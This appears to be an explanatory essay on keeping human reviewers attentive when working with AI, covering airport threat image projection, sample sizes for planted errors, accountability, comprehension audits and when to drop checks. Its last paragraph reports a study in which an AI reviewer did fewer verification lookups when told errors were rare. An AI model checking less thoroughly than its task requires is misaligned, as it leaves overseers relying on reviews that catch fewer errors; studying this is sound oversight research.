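Airports have long used planted errors to deal with rare threats. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In threat image projection, software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat, and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, she examines the bag again without the added image. She also gets a message when she misses an added image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

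The planted images address several causes of careless checking. They make threats less rare, give screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and give supervisors a record of each screener's performance. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on that rate.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The software added a threat image to about one bag in 34. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times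 the odds of passing a covert test.

Screeners found 79% of real items and a higher share of planted images. In an earlier study, screeners at another airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Scores on planted errors can therefore show who checks better but overstate how many real errors they catch.

Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without planted images, so their study supports planting images as a way to measure attention more than as a way to maintain it. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise them. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe after seeing a message that it contains no planted threat.

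### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who misses 2 of 10 planted errors has a measured miss rate of 20%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. To estimate a true miss rate *m* to within a margin *w* with 95% confidence, she has to see about

*n = 3.84 × m × (1 − m) / w²*

planted errors. This assumes that they are a random sample of the errors that matter.

| True miss rate | Needed for ±10 percentage points | Needed for ±5 percentage points |
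|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |

About 60 to 100 planted errors are enough for a rough estimate of one person's miss rate. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

Comparing screeners with one another can take more planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 planted images per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when scores have consequences for screeners, took 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The number of images needed rose as screeners improved, because people who all detect nearly everything are hard to tell apart. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average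 detection rate approaches 90%.

Airport screeners saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. A programmer who reviews 20 pull requests a week, one of them planted with an error, would need more than a year to see 62 planted errors. A team of ten such reviewers would see that many in about six weeks, so a company could measure a team's miss rate long before it could fairly judge an individual.

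Pooled results can hide how little is known about each person. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the researchers secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But with only four swaps per person, any one of the 39 people who missed all of theirs might still normally notice up to half.

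The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also depends on how hard the errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Reviewers need to see correct outputs as well, because someone who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

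Writing realistic errors to plant takes a lot of work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy to catch that the AI systems immediately reached the top of the scale. Making better errors meant deleting text as well as adding mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure. Anyone who plants errors in code or medical records also needs a reliable way to remove them before they cause harm.

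### Making one person responsible

If people check less because someone else shares the job, an organisation can give each checker a different part of it. The AI might look for common bugs while the human judges whether a change does what users need. The human's work then no longer duplicates the AI's, so the collective effort model predicts that she will try harder.

Dividing the job also removes the second check. In the circuit-board experiment, about 18 defects per 1,000 escaped both the robot and the less careful people who followed it. If the robot had inspected half the boards and a person the other half, about 126 per 1,000 would have escaped. Leaving an area to a person alone would make sense only if the robot missed at least roughly half the defects there. Separate areas therefore suit work that the AI does badly or cannot do. No experiment appears to have tested whether separate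 areas make people put in more effort alongside an AI.

Naming one reviewer keeps both checks but makes it possible to trace a missed error to a person. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more and showed less automation bias. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging each time a reviewer overrides an AI, and why. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

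Naming a reviewer is easy but can be unfair. Bodkin and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is blamed for a system she couldn't understand or control. A named reviewer needs enough time to check and the authority to refuse approval. Being named may also do little to increase her effort if errors take years to surface or nobody traces them back to her.

Individual feedback can make the consequences quicker and more certain. It removed the loss of effort in Cymek's control-room experiments, but the partners were presented as human. The closest test with an AI partner is Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues' experiment, in which having an outside human approver mostly left accuracy unchanged. An approver who doesn't know the right answer can't give useful feedback on missed errors. Planting errors makes that feedback possible because the right answer is already known.

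### Judging before seeing the AI's findings

None of these measures stops the AI's answer from influencing what a person sees. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to answer for themselves had seen the AI's answer on the previous screen, so some who repeated it may have been influenced by it rather than trying to earn an easy bonus.

A person who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's marks can't limit her search to the places it marked. Her record also shows what she found without help, which makes individual feedback possible. When her judgement and the AI's disagree, she or a colleague looks again.

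The evidence for having second checkers do their own check before they see the first result comes mainly from studies in which people believed their partner was human. In the Berlin experiments, second checkers who could not see the first result kept up their effort. Breast screening programmes have used this order with AI, by hiding its marks or holding back its alerts until radiologists have read the images, but they did not randomly compare it with showing everything at the start.

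In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people took about 8% longer per statement without the AI's estimate than with it, so having them judge before seeing the estimate would add at least that much time. If a fifth of the statements then needed another 20 seconds because the person's judgment differed from the AI's, the total increase would be about 17%. Showing the AI's findings only when they strongly conflict with the person's judgment, as the German screening alerts do, keeps this extra time down.

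Judging first has two further weaknesses. People may still search less carefully because they expect the AI to point out anything they miss. They may also hold too firmly to their first answer, which would lead to more mistakes where the AI is usually right. Agarwal and colleagues' participants already gave too much weight to their own information.

### Auditing whether people understand what they approve

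A reviewer can have good incentives and see the code before the AI's comments, yet still approve a change she doesn't understand. Bodkin and colleagues fear this is becoming normal in companies that use AI to develop AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

The proposed comprehension audit resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new training method, which may include many pull requests. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice, lasting up to about ninety minutes, so nobody has time to cram.

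At the meeting, the people responsible explain how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. Each important part must have at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field understands this poorly.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, which is meant to make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

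Audits take far more time than planted errors, but a few can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in 20 would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Estimating how common failures are would take more audits than detecting that they exist.

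Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested comprehension audits yet, and they propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company. It would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time, not counting preparation such as training the auditors. If the pilot found few gaps in understanding, it could not show whether staff understood their work well or the audits were too weak to detect the gaps.

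Even a thorough audit would not measure how carefully a reviewer looks for errors, because someone can explain how a program works and still miss a faulty line in it. Audits might make people read more closely, since they may have to explain the work later, but this is untested.

### What researchers have tested with an AI

Few of these measures have direct support from experiments with an AI partner.

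| Measure | Evidence with an AI partner | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for independent work | People accepted fewer answers, with no clear gain in accuracy | – |
| Bonus for finding planted errors | Simulated workers only | – |
| Planted errors without a bonus | Measured how many AI errors experts caught, not whether planting made them more careful | Airport scores predicted results in covert tests |
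| Separate areas | None | Prediction from the collective effort model |
| Accountability | An outside approver mostly left accuracy unchanged | Accountable people checked older automation more |
| Individual feedback | None | Removed loafing beside supposed human partners |
| Judging first | In use, but not compared with other orders | Blinded checkers did not loaf beside supposed human partners |
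| Comprehension audits | None | None |

A finding from human teams is most likely to hold with an AI partner if its cause doesn't depend on the partner being human. Hiding the first checker's marks should keep them from influencing where the second checker looks, whether a person or an AI made them. Individual feedback is less certain to help, since people may loaf alongside an AI mainly because it is reliable rather than because nobody can see their work.

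### The case for dropping the check

All these measures take money or time, and sometimes it is better to stop checking. If a human checker catches very few errors, the organisation pays for her time and waits for her approval but gains little. Her approval may also give managers and customers false confidence and make authors less careful. In the circuit-board example, making the inspector as careful as someone working alone is worth half a cent per toy board and $15 per heart-monitor board, so a measure that costs $1 per board makes sense only for the heart monitors.

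Some evidence supports removing people from part of the work. In the MASAI trial, only one radiologist read most mammograms instead of two, yet more cancers were found. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, fact-checking was most accurate when people judged only the statements on which the AI had low confidence. Where people overrule more correct answers than wrong ones, as the recruiters with the stronger AI did, better incentives may only make them overrule the AI more often.

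The case for dropping the check is weaker when errors are rare but very harmful, because a check can look useless for years before it prevents a disaster. Dropping it can also leave no way to find out how often the AI is wrong. An organisation can estimate this by examining a small random sample very closely. If it finds no errors in 300 outputs, the true error rate is probably below 1%. It can also plant errors to measure what share a routine check would catch. With both figures, it can work out whether the routine check is worth keeping.

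Replacing the human with a second AI may not solve the problem, since an AI reviewer can also check less when it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial figures in drafts written by an AI, and could look up nine lines of a company's accounts. The researchers planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When they told the model that only 3% contained one, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Checking all nine lines caught every planted error, so for this task an organisation could simply require the AI to look up every line. Bodkin and colleagues still oppose relying on AI review alone in AI research, because nobody has shown that it is adequate there.
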